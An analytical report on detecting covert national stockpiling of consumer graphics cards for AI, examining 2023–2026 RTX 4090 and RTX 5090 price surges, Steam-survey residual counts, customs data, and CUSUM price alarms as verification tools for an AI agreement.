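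Unlike bulk buying of graphics cards, a memory shortage also affects unrelated products. Consumer Reports describes the effects on phones, laptops and cars, and quotes Apple's Tim Cook as calling the situation "unsustainable". Laptops with Nvidia's top mobile GPU also became more expensive. The laptop maker XMG blamed "substantial price increases for upcoming GPU shipments", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 stock is looking shakier by the day*. Nvidia also calls this GPU an RTX 5090, but its chip is smaller than the desktop card's, so someone stockpiling only desktop cards would not have caused a shortage of it.

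### The rumour that production would end

On 10 October 2026, two well-known leakers on X claimed that Nvidia would stop using the GB202, the RTX 5090's chip, in gaming cards. According to IT之家's *英伟达否认RTX 5090停产传闻，承认供应链产能受限* (2026), one of them, MEGAsizeGPU, wrote that the chips would go into RTX PRO workstation cards instead. Six days later Jeff Fisher, an Nvidia senior vice-president, denied that production was ending and promised further deliveries, but admitted that supply chain capacity was short. Lilly (2026), in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, attributes the tight supply to high demand and the priority given to AI data centres.

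Later that month, despite the denial, the Hungarian site HardverFokusz reported an anonymous partner's claim that Nvidia had stopped accepting orders for the chip and its memory. A cooler supplier had reportedly received no orders for the second quarter of 2027, but board makers had not been told that the product was ending. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia was still delivering old orders while refusing new ones. The cards that reached Newegg in November don't settle the question, because they could be either a last batch or a sign that supply was recovering.

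Nvidia would have had a good reason to make the switch. In early 2026, the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card cost $13,250, according to Wccftech. It has as much memory as three RTX 5090s (96 GB) but cost more than twice their combined list price of about $6,000. Nvidia could therefore earn more from workstation cards whether it was short of chips or of memory.

The rumour cannot have started the shortage, because third-party sellers were already asking at least $6,395 for an RTX 5090 a month before it. But it may have made the shortage worse. The card's price in Shenzhen rose by nearly 10,000 yuan in just over a week in the second half of October, which seems too fast for memory costs alone to explain.

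If Nvidia moved chips to workstation cards, the effect in shops would look much like covert accumulation. In both cases, a single top model disappears worldwide, its premium rises sharply, and gamers buy the next-best card instead. But a stockpiler takes cards after they leave the factory, while Nvidia would make fewer of them.

### Pallets of gaming cards for AI workstations

Some commercial AI buyers seem to have bought RTX 5090s in bulk. GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* describes photographs that an account called HKECP shared in September 2026, showing pallets of MSI and Gigabyte cards. The accompanying post, in Chinese, says that many Chinese vendors buy up RTX 5090s in various places and build them into AI workstations for sale.

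Zuhair's *NVIDIA's "Banned" RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* describes an earlier sighting, a Reddit photograph that supposedly shows a large shipment of the cards in China. The boxes lack the "v2" label of the version that Nvidia is allowed to export there. Zuhair infers from the card's large memory that most of them would be used for AI, but the photograph does not show who bought them. Hintze also mentions an allegation that thousands of smuggled cards reached Chinese AI companies.

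These photographs are much weaker evidence than the factory managers' accounts from the winter of 2023–24, because nobody has traced the boxes to a workshop or a customer. They also give little indication of how many cards the vendors bought. If a pallet holds 100 cards, five pallets hold 500, which is less than 1 per cent of the 60,000 monthly sales assumed earlier for a top model. The vendors may have bought a hundred times as many, but there is no public figure.

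The cards were a reasonable buy for AI developers at September's prices. GamesRadar+ puts the price of the 96 GB workstation card at $16,000. Three RTX 5090s at $5,000 each offered the same total memory, and three chips instead of one, for $15,000.

By mid-October three RTX 5090s cost more than $24,000. A buyer who mainly needed memory would have done better with the workstation card, unless it had also become much more expensive. Only a buyer who cared more about speed would still have saved money with gaming cards. Demand for AI workstations therefore explains September's prices better than October's.

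### Why the cheap cards doubled too

The price of the RTX 5060 also doubled in Shenzhen, although the card has only 8 GB of memory and is of little use for large AI models. Merchants told Yicai that it cost around 4,000 yuan, up from about 3,000 two weeks earlier and just over 2,000 two months earlier. The price of the RTX 5090 had almost doubled over a few months. The merchants blamed the increases on data centres, which were using some of the same components and had left manufacturers with fewer cards to ship.

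Bulk buying of RTX 5090s could hardly have affected the RTX 5060 this much. Gamers who can't get the top card may buy an RTX 5080, and some RTX 5080 buyers may then settle for an RTX 5070. But the effect should fade long before it reaches a card that costs a twelfth as much as the RTX 5090. In the summer of 2017, mining barely affected the cheapest cards. The RTX 5060's price rise therefore points to a shared supply problem.

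AMD's prices support this explanation. AI developers mostly prefer Nvidia because more AI software runs well on its chips, so a rush to buy cards for AI should raise Nvidia's prices more than AMD's. Nvidia's prices were rising fastest in late August, according to TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026). But by early November AMD's were rising faster, and card prices overall had risen 35 per cent in three months.

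Several Shenzhen merchants said that prices of low-end cards and other PC parts had hardly changed, which is odd if memory was scarce everywhere. They may have meant old models they still had in stock, although in July even the RTX 3050 and the much older GT 1030 were becoming more expensive in China.

It is less clear whether the RTX 5090 rose by more than the shared cause can explain. Suppose the RTX 5060 serves as the control series. The answer then depends on how we subtract its rise:

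- **As a percentage of recent prices.** Both cards roughly doubled, so nothing remains for AI buyers to explain.
- **As a cost per gigabyte.** The RTX 5060 rose by 2,000 yuan, or 250 yuan per gigabyte. For 32 GB that makes 8,000 yuan, but the RTX 5090 rose by up to 25,000, which leaves about 17,000 unexplained.
- **As a multiple of the list price.** At about $600, the RTX 5060 cost twice its American list price of $299. The RTX 5090 cost 3.75 times its own, or 87 per cent more than if it had merely doubled.

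Cost per gigabyte is the right basis for comparison if sellers were only passing on the price of memory, but percentages make more sense if manufacturers were cutting deliveries of every model by a similar fraction. The list prices cover a longer period and suggest that the gap between the RTX 5090 and other cards opened before the October rush. In Connor's ten-country figures, the RTX 5090 already cost 84 per cent more at the start of September than it would have if its price had risen only as much as the average card's.

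We cannot attribute the extra rise to AI demand alone, whichever method we use. Nvidia may have been sending the chip to workstation cards, and speculators may have been buying in case production ended. Used card prices are just as hard to interpret. Murtaza (2026), in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*, reports that the RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX both rose by 27 per cent in six weeks. The AMD card's 24 GB of memory would appeal to AI developers, but the RTX 5080 has only 16 GB and rose just as much, perhaps because gamers were buying it in place of the RTX 5090.

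A better comparison is with the RTX 5090D, a version that Nvidia made for China with weaker AI performance. The 5090D is nearly as fast in games, but merchants in Shenzhen were asking about 30,000 yuan for it and over 50,000 for the RTX 5090. Few gamers would pay an extra 20,000 yuan for AI performance they don't use, so some buyers probably wanted the RTX 5090 for AI. Traders may also have valued it because they could sell it abroad for as much. The price gap reflects what the marginal buyer would pay, not how many cards AI buyers took. If smugglers brought in only a few hundred cards, a few hundred keen buyers would have been enough to support that price.

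The gap then narrowed. In the month to early December, the RTX 5090's price fell by almost 15 per cent, while PlayGround.ru reported a rise of 22.7 per cent for AMD's RX 9060 XT with 16 GB. This made the RTX 5090 about 30 per cent cheaper relative to the AMD card. The change could have meant that a bulk buyer had finished, but new deliveries or disappointed speculators selling their cards would have had the same effect.

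### A covert buyer among commercial ones

Suppose an analyst could prove that AI buyers caused the RTX 5090's entire extra price rise of 87 per cent. Using the earlier illustrative figures of 60,000 normal sales a month, a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, those buyers would have been taking about 50,000 extra cards a month. If a state was secretly buying 10,000 of these, the extra rise would have been about 63 per cent without its purchases.

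The state would have raised the price by about 14 per cent, slightly more than it would have in a calm market. But the analyst would have to know how many cards the commercial buyers took to notice this, and nobody publishes that number.

Neither the choice of cards nor secrecy would distinguish a state from a commercial buyer. Anyone who brings RTX 5090s into China is evading American export controls, so commercial importers also use intermediaries and hide their customers. A state could also order finished workstations instead of cards. With eight cards in each, 3,750 workstations would hold 30,000 cards, and the many small vendors who built them would not need to know who the final customer was.

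An agreement to limit AI would make this disguise less effective. Scher and colleagues' draft would require companies to declare their large clusters, so open bulk buying would probably shrink and an unexplained shortage of top gaming cards would be more suspicious than in 2026. But a workstation with eight RTX 5090s has 256 GB of memory, far below the draft's limit of 1,280 GB. Companies could still buy such machines legally, and a state could order from the same vendors.

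## Market data and the count of missing cards

An observer could look for a hidden stockpile by counting cards instead of watching prices. If manufacturers have shipped 800,000 cards of one model, and gamers, shops and known companies hold 750,000 of them, somebody else must have the other 50,000.

A count of missing cards could reveal a buyer who purchases too slowly to move prices much, because the count depends on how many cards the buyer has collected rather than how fast. Buying 30,000 cards over two years would barely move the price, but the cards would still be missing from gamers' PCs.

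Shipments also help to explain a price rise. If prices and shipments rise together, people probably want more cards. If prices rise while shipments fall, scarce or expensive supply is the more likely cause. Both happened in 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports that 12.5 million cards shipped worldwide in the second quarter, the most since early 2022, although prices were climbing. Shipments fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) explains that buyers had rushed to beat the price rises, and that expensive memory then raised prices beyond what many people would pay. This fits the memory shortage better than a wave of secret buying, but the totals cover every model, and shipments of the RTX 5090 may have moved differently.

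### What each series covers

| Series | What it records | Delay | Mainland China | Could a stockpiling state distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price trackers | Shops' asking prices | Hours | Only Chinese trackers | Yes, for shops at home |
| Stock trackers | Whether a shop accepts orders | Minutes | Rarely | Yes, for shops at home |
| eBay and StockX | Prices that buyers paid | Days | Hardly at all | Not easily |
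| Xianyu | Asking prices for resold goods | Hours | Yes | Yes, if China is the stockpiler |
| Jon Peddie Research | Cards shipped worldwide | Two months | Within the total | Not easily |
| Taiwanese board makers' revenue | Sales of all their products | About ten days | Within the total | Not easily |
| Nvidia's revenue | Sales by broad business line | Three to four weeks | Within the total | Not easily |
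| Customs statistics | Value and quantity by product code | One to two months | Yes | Yes, for its own figures |
| Steam hardware survey | Share of gamers' PCs with each card | Days | Within the total | Only by blocking Steam |

### Prices and stock levels

Price trackers such as PCPartPicker collect the asking prices of online shops, mostly in North America and Europe. Chinese comparison sites do the same for Taobao and JD.com. Stock trackers check whether a shop's page accepts orders. They exist to alert shoppers, so few publish a long history. They also don't distinguish a shop with one card left from a shop with a thousand.

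Completed sales are better evidence than asking prices, but the record is short. Wilson chose StockX over eBay because eBay listings often lack any check on the product's quality or delivery. StockX showed daily prices only for the previous three months, and its longer charts averaged several days, so an analyst who wants a longer daily history has to save the prices as they appear. Even during the 2021 shortage, board makers' cards typically went some days without a sale on StockX.

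The obvious place to look in mainland China is Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Its listings show asking prices, but buyers and sellers often agree on a different price in private messages. The Chinese government could also order Xianyu, Taobao and JD.com to hide listings. An observer might not recognise this as interference, because Nvidia and several board makers took down their RTX 4090 listings on their own in October 2023.

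### Shipments and revenue

Peddie's figures are the best-known public count of graphics cards, but they are too coarse to reveal a stockpile of 30,000. Peddie rounds the free quarterly figure to the nearest 100,000 cards, and published the one for the third quarter of 2026 on 30 November, two months after the quarter ended. For the second quarter, the figure was 12 million in the headline and 12.5 million in the text, a gap of half a million. The full report costs $3,000 and adds details such as each supplier's market share, but its advertised contents don't include sales by model. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* gives Nvidia's share as roughly 89 per cent, or about 10 million cards of all kinds.

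Companies listed in Taiwan publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. These reports are the fastest official source on the board makers Asus, MSI and Gigabyte, but they give company totals, and all three companies also sell laptops, motherboards and servers. A good month for AI servers could easily add as much revenue as selling 30,000 RTX 4090s. Palit and Colorful, whose cards turned up in the Chinese conversion workshops, are private and don't publish monthly revenue.

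Nvidia's accounts have become less useful because the company stopped reporting gaming revenue separately after the quarter that ended on 25 January 2026. It now combines gaming with workstation cards, automotive products and some smaller lines under the name Edge Computing. Our World in Data (2026) compared the eight quarters that Nvidia reported in both formats and found that Edge Computing revenue equals the sum of the old categories.

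For the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres and $8.2 billion from everything else. Thirty thousand RTX 5090s at list price would be $60 million, or 0.7 per cent of that $8.2 billion. Gaming and workstation cards are now reported in the same line, so the revenue figures don't show whether Nvidia has moved chips from one to the other, which is one of the main confounders of 2026. Wccftech reports that Edge Computing revenue rose 29 per cent year on year in the first quarter under the new format because workstation demand was strong, although consumer PC demand had slowed.

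If a state buys cards through ordinary-looking customers, Nvidia's accounts and those of listed Taiwanese companies can be accurate without showing where the cards went. The state would not need to persuade these companies to falsify their accounts, and it could hardly do so.

### Why customs codes cannot pick out a model

Customs statistics do cover trade into mainland China, but their product codes are too broad to identify particular graphics cards. Nearly every country classifies goods with the same six-digit codes. Graphics cards usually fall under 8473.30, which covers computer parts and accessories, including motherboards and cases. Countries may add their own digits, but these finer codes don't distinguish an RTX 4090 from an RTX 4060, and a data-centre GPU on a plug-in card can have the same code as both.

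The recorded value of imports doesn't show whether a shipment contained gaming cards or data-center GPUs. A shipment of 10,000 RTX 4090s at $1,600 each adds $16 million to the month's imports, and so do 512 H100s at Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,250 each. Import records list a card inside a complete PC under a code for computers and a bare graphics chip under a code for processors, so a buyer can also choose which category the purchase appears in.

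If a government delays or withholds its import figures, analysts can use exporting countries' records of the same trade. But goods often pass through Hong Kong or another hub, and the importing and exporting countries' figures rarely match even when both report honestly. Smuggled cards may appear only as legal exports to the country where the smuggler bought them.

### The Steam hardware survey

Steam, an online shop and launcher for PC games, provides the only regular public data on which cards people use. Each month its owner, Valve, surveys randomly selected users and publishes the share of PCs with each card, usually within days of the month's end. Steam describes the survey as optional and anonymous.

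The RTX 5070 was the most common card in November 2026, found in 3.68 per cent of the surveyed PCs, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. Judd's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all graphics hardware at 72.3 per cent, AMD's at 19.2 and Intel's at 8.

If the survey sampled a million PCs at random, it could just about detect a stockpile of 30,000 RTX 4090s. With the card in 0.62 per cent of the sampled PCs, the standard error would be 0.008 percentage points, or about 10,000 cards in a population of 132 million. The stockpile would amount to 0.023 points.

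The real survey moves far more than that because the mix of people who answer keeps changing. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 leaps to top of the Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the card's share rose from 1.88 per cent in October 2025 to 2.87 per cent in January 2026 and 9.42 per cent in February. If the February jump were real, gamers would have acquired more than 8 million RTX 5070s in a month, but manufacturers ship only about 4 million graphics cards a month across all models. In the same month, the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 31 percentage points to 55 per cent.

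The Lunar New Year holiday probably brought many Chinese players online at once. TweakTown adds that Asian internet cafés may have contributed extra data, and PC Gamer mentions new regional pricing in China. TechSpot regards such jumps as sampling noise and says the figures usually return to normal a month later.

This distortion also affects comparisons between cards. Between January and February, the RTX 5070's share grew by a factor of 3.3, the RTX 4060's by 1.7 and the RTX 5060's by 1.6. An analyst using the RTX 5060 as a control series would have concluded that the RTX 5070's relative popularity had doubled in four weeks.

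Errors in the other direction would cause false alarms. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* reports that 25.90 per cent of surveyed users had 16 GB of graphics memory in July 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) puts the share at 17.07 per cent in November. Across 132 million users, that drop would mean almost 12 million cards with enough memory to be useful for AI had vanished in four months. Judd thinks the swings in the memory results look more like a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects hardware, which is surely right.

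The survey can also omit a whole model. AMD released the RX 9070 XT in March 2025, but Schroth (2026), in *August Steam Survey*, notes that it was still absent in April 2026. A count of missing cards based on that month's survey would have treated every RX 9070 XT as hidden. New cards can also take months to appear. Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 4090 first appeared in the data for January 2023, three months after its launch.

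### Counting the missing RTX 4090s of late 2023

The count of missing cards, or residual count, is a subtraction:

missing cards = cards shipped − cards in gamers' PCs − cards in shops and warehouses − known commercial holdings

The second term comes from the Steam survey. At the end of November 2023, Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 4090 had a 0.62 per cent share in the latest survey. Valve's figure for Steam's users is older, at 132 million a month for 2021, as reported in PC Gamer's *Steam had 69 million daily users in 2021* (2022). Multiplying the two gives about 818,000 cards. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the share would change this by 132,000 cards, more than four times the stockpile we are looking for.

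An error of that size is quite likely. The latest survey at the time was probably October's, and TechSpot names October 2023 as one of the months with drastically different results. Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU* gives the card's share in another month's survey as 0.96 per cent. People bought more RTX 4090s between the two surveys, so part of the 0.34-point gap is real, but nobody can say how much.

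The number of users is just as doubtful. TechPowerUp relays a figure of over 220 million monthly users by 2025, which Valve hasn't confirmed but is plausible. Steam's peak number of concurrent users was 27.4 million in 2021, and gamedevreports, in *Valve*, gives a record of 42 million from a 2026 Valve talk. If monthly users grew in proportion, there are now about 200 million. Steady growth from 132 to 220 million would put the 2023 figure at 176 million, and the number of RTX 4090s at nearly 1.1 million.

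No public source reports how many RTX 4090s Nvidia had shipped, so the first term has to be a guess. An illustrative 60,000 a month gives 780,000 cards for October 2022 to October 2023, which is fewer than Steam users appeared to own. The table also includes results for 75,000 a month. Every row uses assumed figures of 60,000 cards in shops and warehouses and 10,000 at known companies.

| Cards shipped per month | Steam users | RTX 4090 share | Cards shipped | Cards in gamers' PCs | Missing cards |
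|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 132 million | 0.62% | 780,000 | 818,000 | −108,000 |
| 75,000 | 132 million | 0.62% | 975,000 | 818,000 | 87,000 |
| 75,000 | 132 million | 0.52% | 975,000 | 686,000 | 219,000 |
| 75,000 | 132 million | 0.72% | 975,000 | 950,000 | −45,000 |
| 75,000 | 176 million | 0.62% | 975,000 | 1,091,000 | −186,000 |

A negative number of missing cards is impossible, so at least one input in each of those three rows must be wrong. The positive results are no more trustworthy, since they are based on the same kind of guesses.

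The error in the count determines how large a stockpile would have to be to show up. This estimate uses a midpoint of 176 million users and assumes that the share could easily be off by 0.1 points, the user figure by 44 million and shipments by 15,000 a month. These errors amount to 176,000, 273,000 and 195,000 cards. If they are unrelated, they combine to about 380,000 cards, the square root of the sum of their squares. That is nearly half of the 780,000 cards in the first row, and more than twelve times a stockpile of 30,000. The largest stockpiles that IAPS forecast, of a million cards or more, might exceed the error, but a buyer on that scale could spread the purchases over several models.

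### Cards that are missing for innocent reasons

Exact figures for shipments and Steam users would still leave some cards unaccounted for, because many cards never run Steam. AI hobbyists, video editors and university laboratories bought RTX 4090s for work. Some gamers use other stores. The Epic Games Store reported a record 78 million monthly users on PC for 2025, though many surely have Steam too. If one RTX 4090 in ten never ran Steam, that would account for 78,000 of the illustrative 780,000.

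The amount of unsold stock is also uncertain. No shop's inventory would have included the trader's piles of RTX 4090s in Vietnam, for example, and cards on their way from a factory to a distributor go uncounted for some weeks. More people hoard during a shortage, so more cards are missing for innocent reasons just when an analyst is most likely to be counting.

The number of users also differs from the number of PCs. Dozens of people may play on one card in an internet café in a month, so multiplying by users overestimates the number of cards. But Valve found that more than half of active users played on more than one device in 2025, according to gamedevreports. Some of them have two gaming PCs with a good card in each, which leads to an underestimate, while others have one PC and a handheld console. Nobody outside Valve can tell which error is larger.

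The count is more useful for tracking changes than for measuring a stockpile's total size. If the same fraction of owners avoids Steam every year, a twelve-month average of the survey would not falsely suggest a new stockpile each year. Averaging would also smooth out the swings around Lunar New Year. If shipments of a model continued at the old rate while its number on Steam stopped growing, that would be a good reason to investigate, although a boom in open commercial AI use would produce the same pattern.

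### What manufacturers could add

Monthly shipment figures by model and country would replace the worst guess in the calculation with data. Nvidia knows how many chips of each kind it sells, and board makers know how many cards they build and which distributors receive them. Under an AI agreement, an inspectorate could collect these figures confidentially, so competitors would not see them.

Nvidia might also be able to replace the Steam estimate. If its software still reports how people use their cards, as investors alleged it did during the first mining boom, Nvidia could count the RTX 4090s that had ever come online, including those owned by hobbyists and customers of other game shops. This count would be the closest substitute for counting miners' cards from the Ethereum hashrate.

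Some cards would still stay offline for innocent reasons. If 5 per cent of 780,000 cards did, that would be 39,000, again more than the stockpile. Serial numbers could narrow the search by linking each card to the distributor that received it. Suppose 95 per cent of cards normally come online within six months, but only 30 per cent of one distributor's 5,000 do. About 3,250 cards would then need an explanation, and inspectors would know to ask that distributor. This would make Aarne and Petrie's random checks on distributors much better targeted.

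A careful state could defeat a simple version of this check by plugging each card into an ordinary PC once before moving it to a hidden hall. At ten minutes a card, 30,000 cards would take 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three people.

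## Turning a price series into an alarm

Public data are too coarse to count 30,000 missing cards, so an observer who wants early warning has to rely mainly on prices. A high price alone is weak evidence of bulk buying, but the observer can estimate what the price should have been, measure the gap, and set an alarm for when the gap gets too large. Factories use similar methods to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

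### Predicting the price

An observer starts by predicting a card's price from publicly measurable causes. In a mining boom, the obvious one is the price of Ether. Torres-González (2025), in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, compared Ether's price with daily Amazon prices for AMD's RX 6700 XT from April 2021 to April 2022. In the long run, a 1 per cent rise in Ether was associated with a rise in the card's price of 0.31 per cent in the United States, 0.33 per cent in Germany and 0.60 per cent in Japan. The same-day response was not significant, so a detector should allow some weeks for prices to adjust.

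The American price had a standard deviation, or typical distance from its average, of 17 per cent. Ether and a time trend accounted for half of the variance, which would leave a standard deviation of about 12 per cent. They accounted for only 18 per cent of the variance in the German price. Even these results overstate how well the method would have worked in 2021, because Torres-González fitted the relationship to the same year of prices that it explains, and an observer at the time would have had to guess it.

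Memory was the obvious cause of higher graphics card prices in 2026. TechSpot (2026) found in August that two of Nvidia's 16 GB cards cost about $300 more than at launch, close to the increase it had expected from memory prices. At that rate, the RTX 5090's 32 GB would add about $600. The card's American price was $2,900 above list, so memory left about $2,300 of the increase unexplained.

### Subtracting a control series

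The prediction will miss some causes, such as a tariff that nobody included. A control series removes any that affect both cards equally:

remainder = (actual − predicted change of the suspect card) − (actual − predicted change of the control)

Suppose the suspect card's price rises by 20 per cent when the rise expected from memory costs is 6 per cent, and the control's rises by 8 per cent when the expected rise is 3 per cent. The unexplained rises are 14 and 5 percentage points, a difference of 9.

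Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 pricing is too damn high* (2023) made this kind of comparison informally. The RTX 4090 rose from about $1,550 in June to over $2,000 in December, while prices for the RTX 4070 Ti and cheaper Nvidia cards stayed roughly flat. This pointed to a cause specific to the RTX 4090, which Tom's Hardware identified as the export rule.

The RTX 4080 would have been a poor control. Its price rose by about 10 per cent from early November, apparently because of the RTX 4090 shortage, so subtracting that rise would have hidden part of the shortage's effect. The same problem arose in 2026, when TechSpot described the RTX 5080 as effectively Nvidia's top gaming option because the RTX 5090 was so scarce. A cheap card avoids this problem, but its price shares fewer ordinary causes with the suspect card's price.

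Whether a card's price rise looks unusual can depend on which cards it is compared with. Between July and August 2026, the price of the RTX 5090 rose by 23 per cent in the United States. The RTX 5080 rose by 24 per cent, so the RTX 5090 shows no excess rise against it. The 13 other cards that TechSpot tracked rose by 15 per cent on average, which gives an excess of 8 percentage points. The result is clearer for April to July, when TechSpot found that the RTX 5090 rose by 12 per cent across ten countries while other cards were essentially flat.

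### How much prices move anyway

Card prices move every month for reasons nobody can identify, and the remainder has to stand out from this noise. The spread of price changes between models in a single month roughly measures the noise. In November 2023, TechSpot listed one-month changes in the eBay prices of 30 used cards, and their standard deviation was 4.5 percentage points. For the cheapest new versions of 11 current cards, excluding the RTX 4090, it was 4.9 points. A standard deviation of 5 points therefore seems reasonable for a quiet market. In the disturbed American market of July to August 2026, it was about 14 points.

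As calculated earlier, buying 30,000 cards of one model over three months raises its price by about 11 per cent, and spreading the purchase over 24 months raises it by 1.4 per cent. The fast purchase puts the price 2.2 standard deviations above normal in a quiet month and 0.8 in a disturbed one. The slow purchase puts it only 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations above normal, respectively.

Averaging across countries reduces the noise. For July to August 2026, using the average of TechSpot's ten countries instead of the American price cuts the spread from 14 points to about 6. But averaging also dilutes the effect of a purchase that raises prices in only one country. A 21 per cent rise there raises the ten-country average by only 2.1 per cent.

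### Where to set the threshold

An alarm's detection power is the probability that it sounds during a covert accumulation. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it sounds within a stated period when there is no accumulation. Lowering the threshold raises both. The table shows this for the fast purchase, assuming monthly tests and normally distributed noise.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarm rate per month | False alarm rate per year | Detection power in a quiet month | Detection power in a disturbed month |
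|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 87% | 88% | 42% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 24% | 58% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 21% | 1% |

An observer who tests every month for a year with a threshold of 2 has a 24 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing ten GPU models instead of one would make a false alarm much more likely.

### Adding up the months

A monthly test ignores what happened in earlier months. A covert buyer keeps the price up for as long as the buying lasts, so several slightly high months in a row are more suspicious than one. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and iTeh's *Control charts* describes the international standard that now covers it. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the formula:

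C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the remainder in month t, measured in standard deviations, and C(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k each month keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero stops a run of low prices from masking a later rise. The alarm sounds when C(t) exceeds a threshold, h. The best value for k is half the shift the observer wants to detect.

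For the fast purchase in a quiet market, k should be about 1. With h at 1.53, Bourazas's table gives an average of 100 months between false alarms. An average month of the purchase adds 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 to the total, which reaches 2.4 after two months. The alarm would therefore typically sound in the second month, while the buyer is still a third short of the target.

In a disturbed market, the purchase adds 0.8 a month and the allowance subtracts 1, so the total tends to stay near zero. The average delay before an alarm is about 11 months, according to an approximation in Bourazas, but the buyer finishes in three. The slow purchase needs a smaller allowance, k. With k at 0.1 and the same false alarm rate, the average delay in a quiet market is about 27 months, three months after the last card arrives.

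### Why persistent shocks spoil the gain

Waiting helps because random ups and downs partly cancel. If each month's noise is independent of the last, averaging n months divides the noise by √n, which is 1.7 for three months and 4.9 for 24. But if a late shipment makes a card expensive in May, the card will probably still be expensive in June. If half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, 24 months contain only about as much information as eight independent ones.

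| Purchase of 30,000 cards | Market | After one month | Whole period, independent noise | Whole period, half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 months | Quiet | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Over 3 months | Disturbed | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Over 24 months | Quiet | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Over 24 months | Disturbed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

*Figures are the distance above normal, in standard deviations.*

Persistent noise also causes more false alarms. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to average 200 periods between false alarms averages only 38 if half of each deviation carries over to the next period. The usual remedy is to predict each month's value from the previous one and add up only the surprises. But a steady purchase counts fully as a surprise only in its first month. After that, the model attributes half of its effect to carry-over. If shocks never fade, only the first month is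 informative, so two years of data are no better than one month.

It is unclear how long shocks to card prices last. For the American price of the RX 6700 XT, Torres-González could not rule out that shocks were permanent. But the gap between that price and the one predicted from Ether closed by about 8 per cent a day, which would leave about a tenth of it after a month. Subtracting a good prediction from the price may therefore remove most of the persistence as well as some of the noise. The American result for the gap is borderline, because it passes the cut-off that Torres-González used but narrowly misses the stricter one that statisticians normally apply when they have estimated the relationship from the same data.

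### The smallest detectable purchase

The price formula and the noise together determine how small a purchase the alarm can catch. Let σ be the monthly noise, n the number of months of buying, and m the number of standard deviations by which the average remainder has to stand out. The price then has to rise by mσ ÷ √n. As before, Q is normal monthly sales, d and s are the demand and supply elasticities, and a price rise of r takes purchases of r × Q × (d + s) a month. Multiplying by n months gives the smallest detectable total:

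N = m × σ × Q × (d + s) × √n

Setting m at 2.5 gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per test and a detection power of about 80 per cent. The table uses the earlier illustrative values of 60,000 cards a month for Q and 1.5 for d + s.

| Monthly noise | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (quiet, one country) | 11,000 | 19,000 | 39,000 | 55,000 |
| 5%, half carries over | 11,000 | 26,000 | 64,000 | 93,000 |
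| 6% (disturbed, ten-country average) | 14,000 | 23,000 | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| 14% (disturbed, one country) | 32,000 | 55,000 | 109,000 | 154,000 |
| 14%, half carries over | 32,000 | 74,000 | 178,000 | 260,000 |

A purchase of 30,000 cards in three months is detectable in a quiet market, but in a disturbed market only if the ten-country average is used and the price rises in all ten countries. The same purchase spread over a year or more is too small to detect in any row of the table.

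The number of cards someone can buy at a given risk grows with the square root of the buying period, so taking eight times as long allows nearly three times as many. If shocks never fade, the number grows in proportion to the period, and even in a quiet market the 24-month figure becomes 270,000. All these numbers double if the elasticities sum to 3 and halve if they sum to 0.75. The figures for slow purchases are probably higher than the table's, because Nvidia has time to raise production.

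### The alarms of 2017 to 2026

The late 2023 surge shows how the detector would have worked. In TechSpot's figures, the RTX 4090 rose 6 per cent within days of the export rule. That is 1.3 standard deviations in a quiet market, so the running total is 0.3 after subtracting the allowance. By November the card was 25 per cent above its starting price, while the 11 other current cards had fallen by an average of 4 per cent since October. This gap of 29 points adds almost 5 to the total, more than three times the threshold of 1.53.

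The next table applies the same reasoning, more roughly, to seven episodes. "Known causes" are those whose effects an observer could have predicted from public data, such as Ether's price.

| Episode | Price alone | After a control series | After known causes too | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017, mid-range cards | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | Mining |
| Early 2018, most cards | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | Mining |
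| 2020–22, most cards | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | Mining, pandemic demand, chip shortage |
| Late 2023, RTX 4090 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Export rule, hoarding, AI demand |
| Late 2024, RTX 4090 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Reported end of production |
| Early 2025, new and old cards | Alarm | Silent | Silent | Launch shortage, tariffs |
| 2026, RTX 5090 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Memory shortage, AI demand, speculation |

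An alarm based on price alone would have gone off seven times in ten years. The control series rules out one alarm, because the shortage of early 2025 also affected old and cheap cards. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 4060 for $460 is the current best-selling GPU* describes high prices and poor availability across the range. Three more alarms have known causes, which leaves three.

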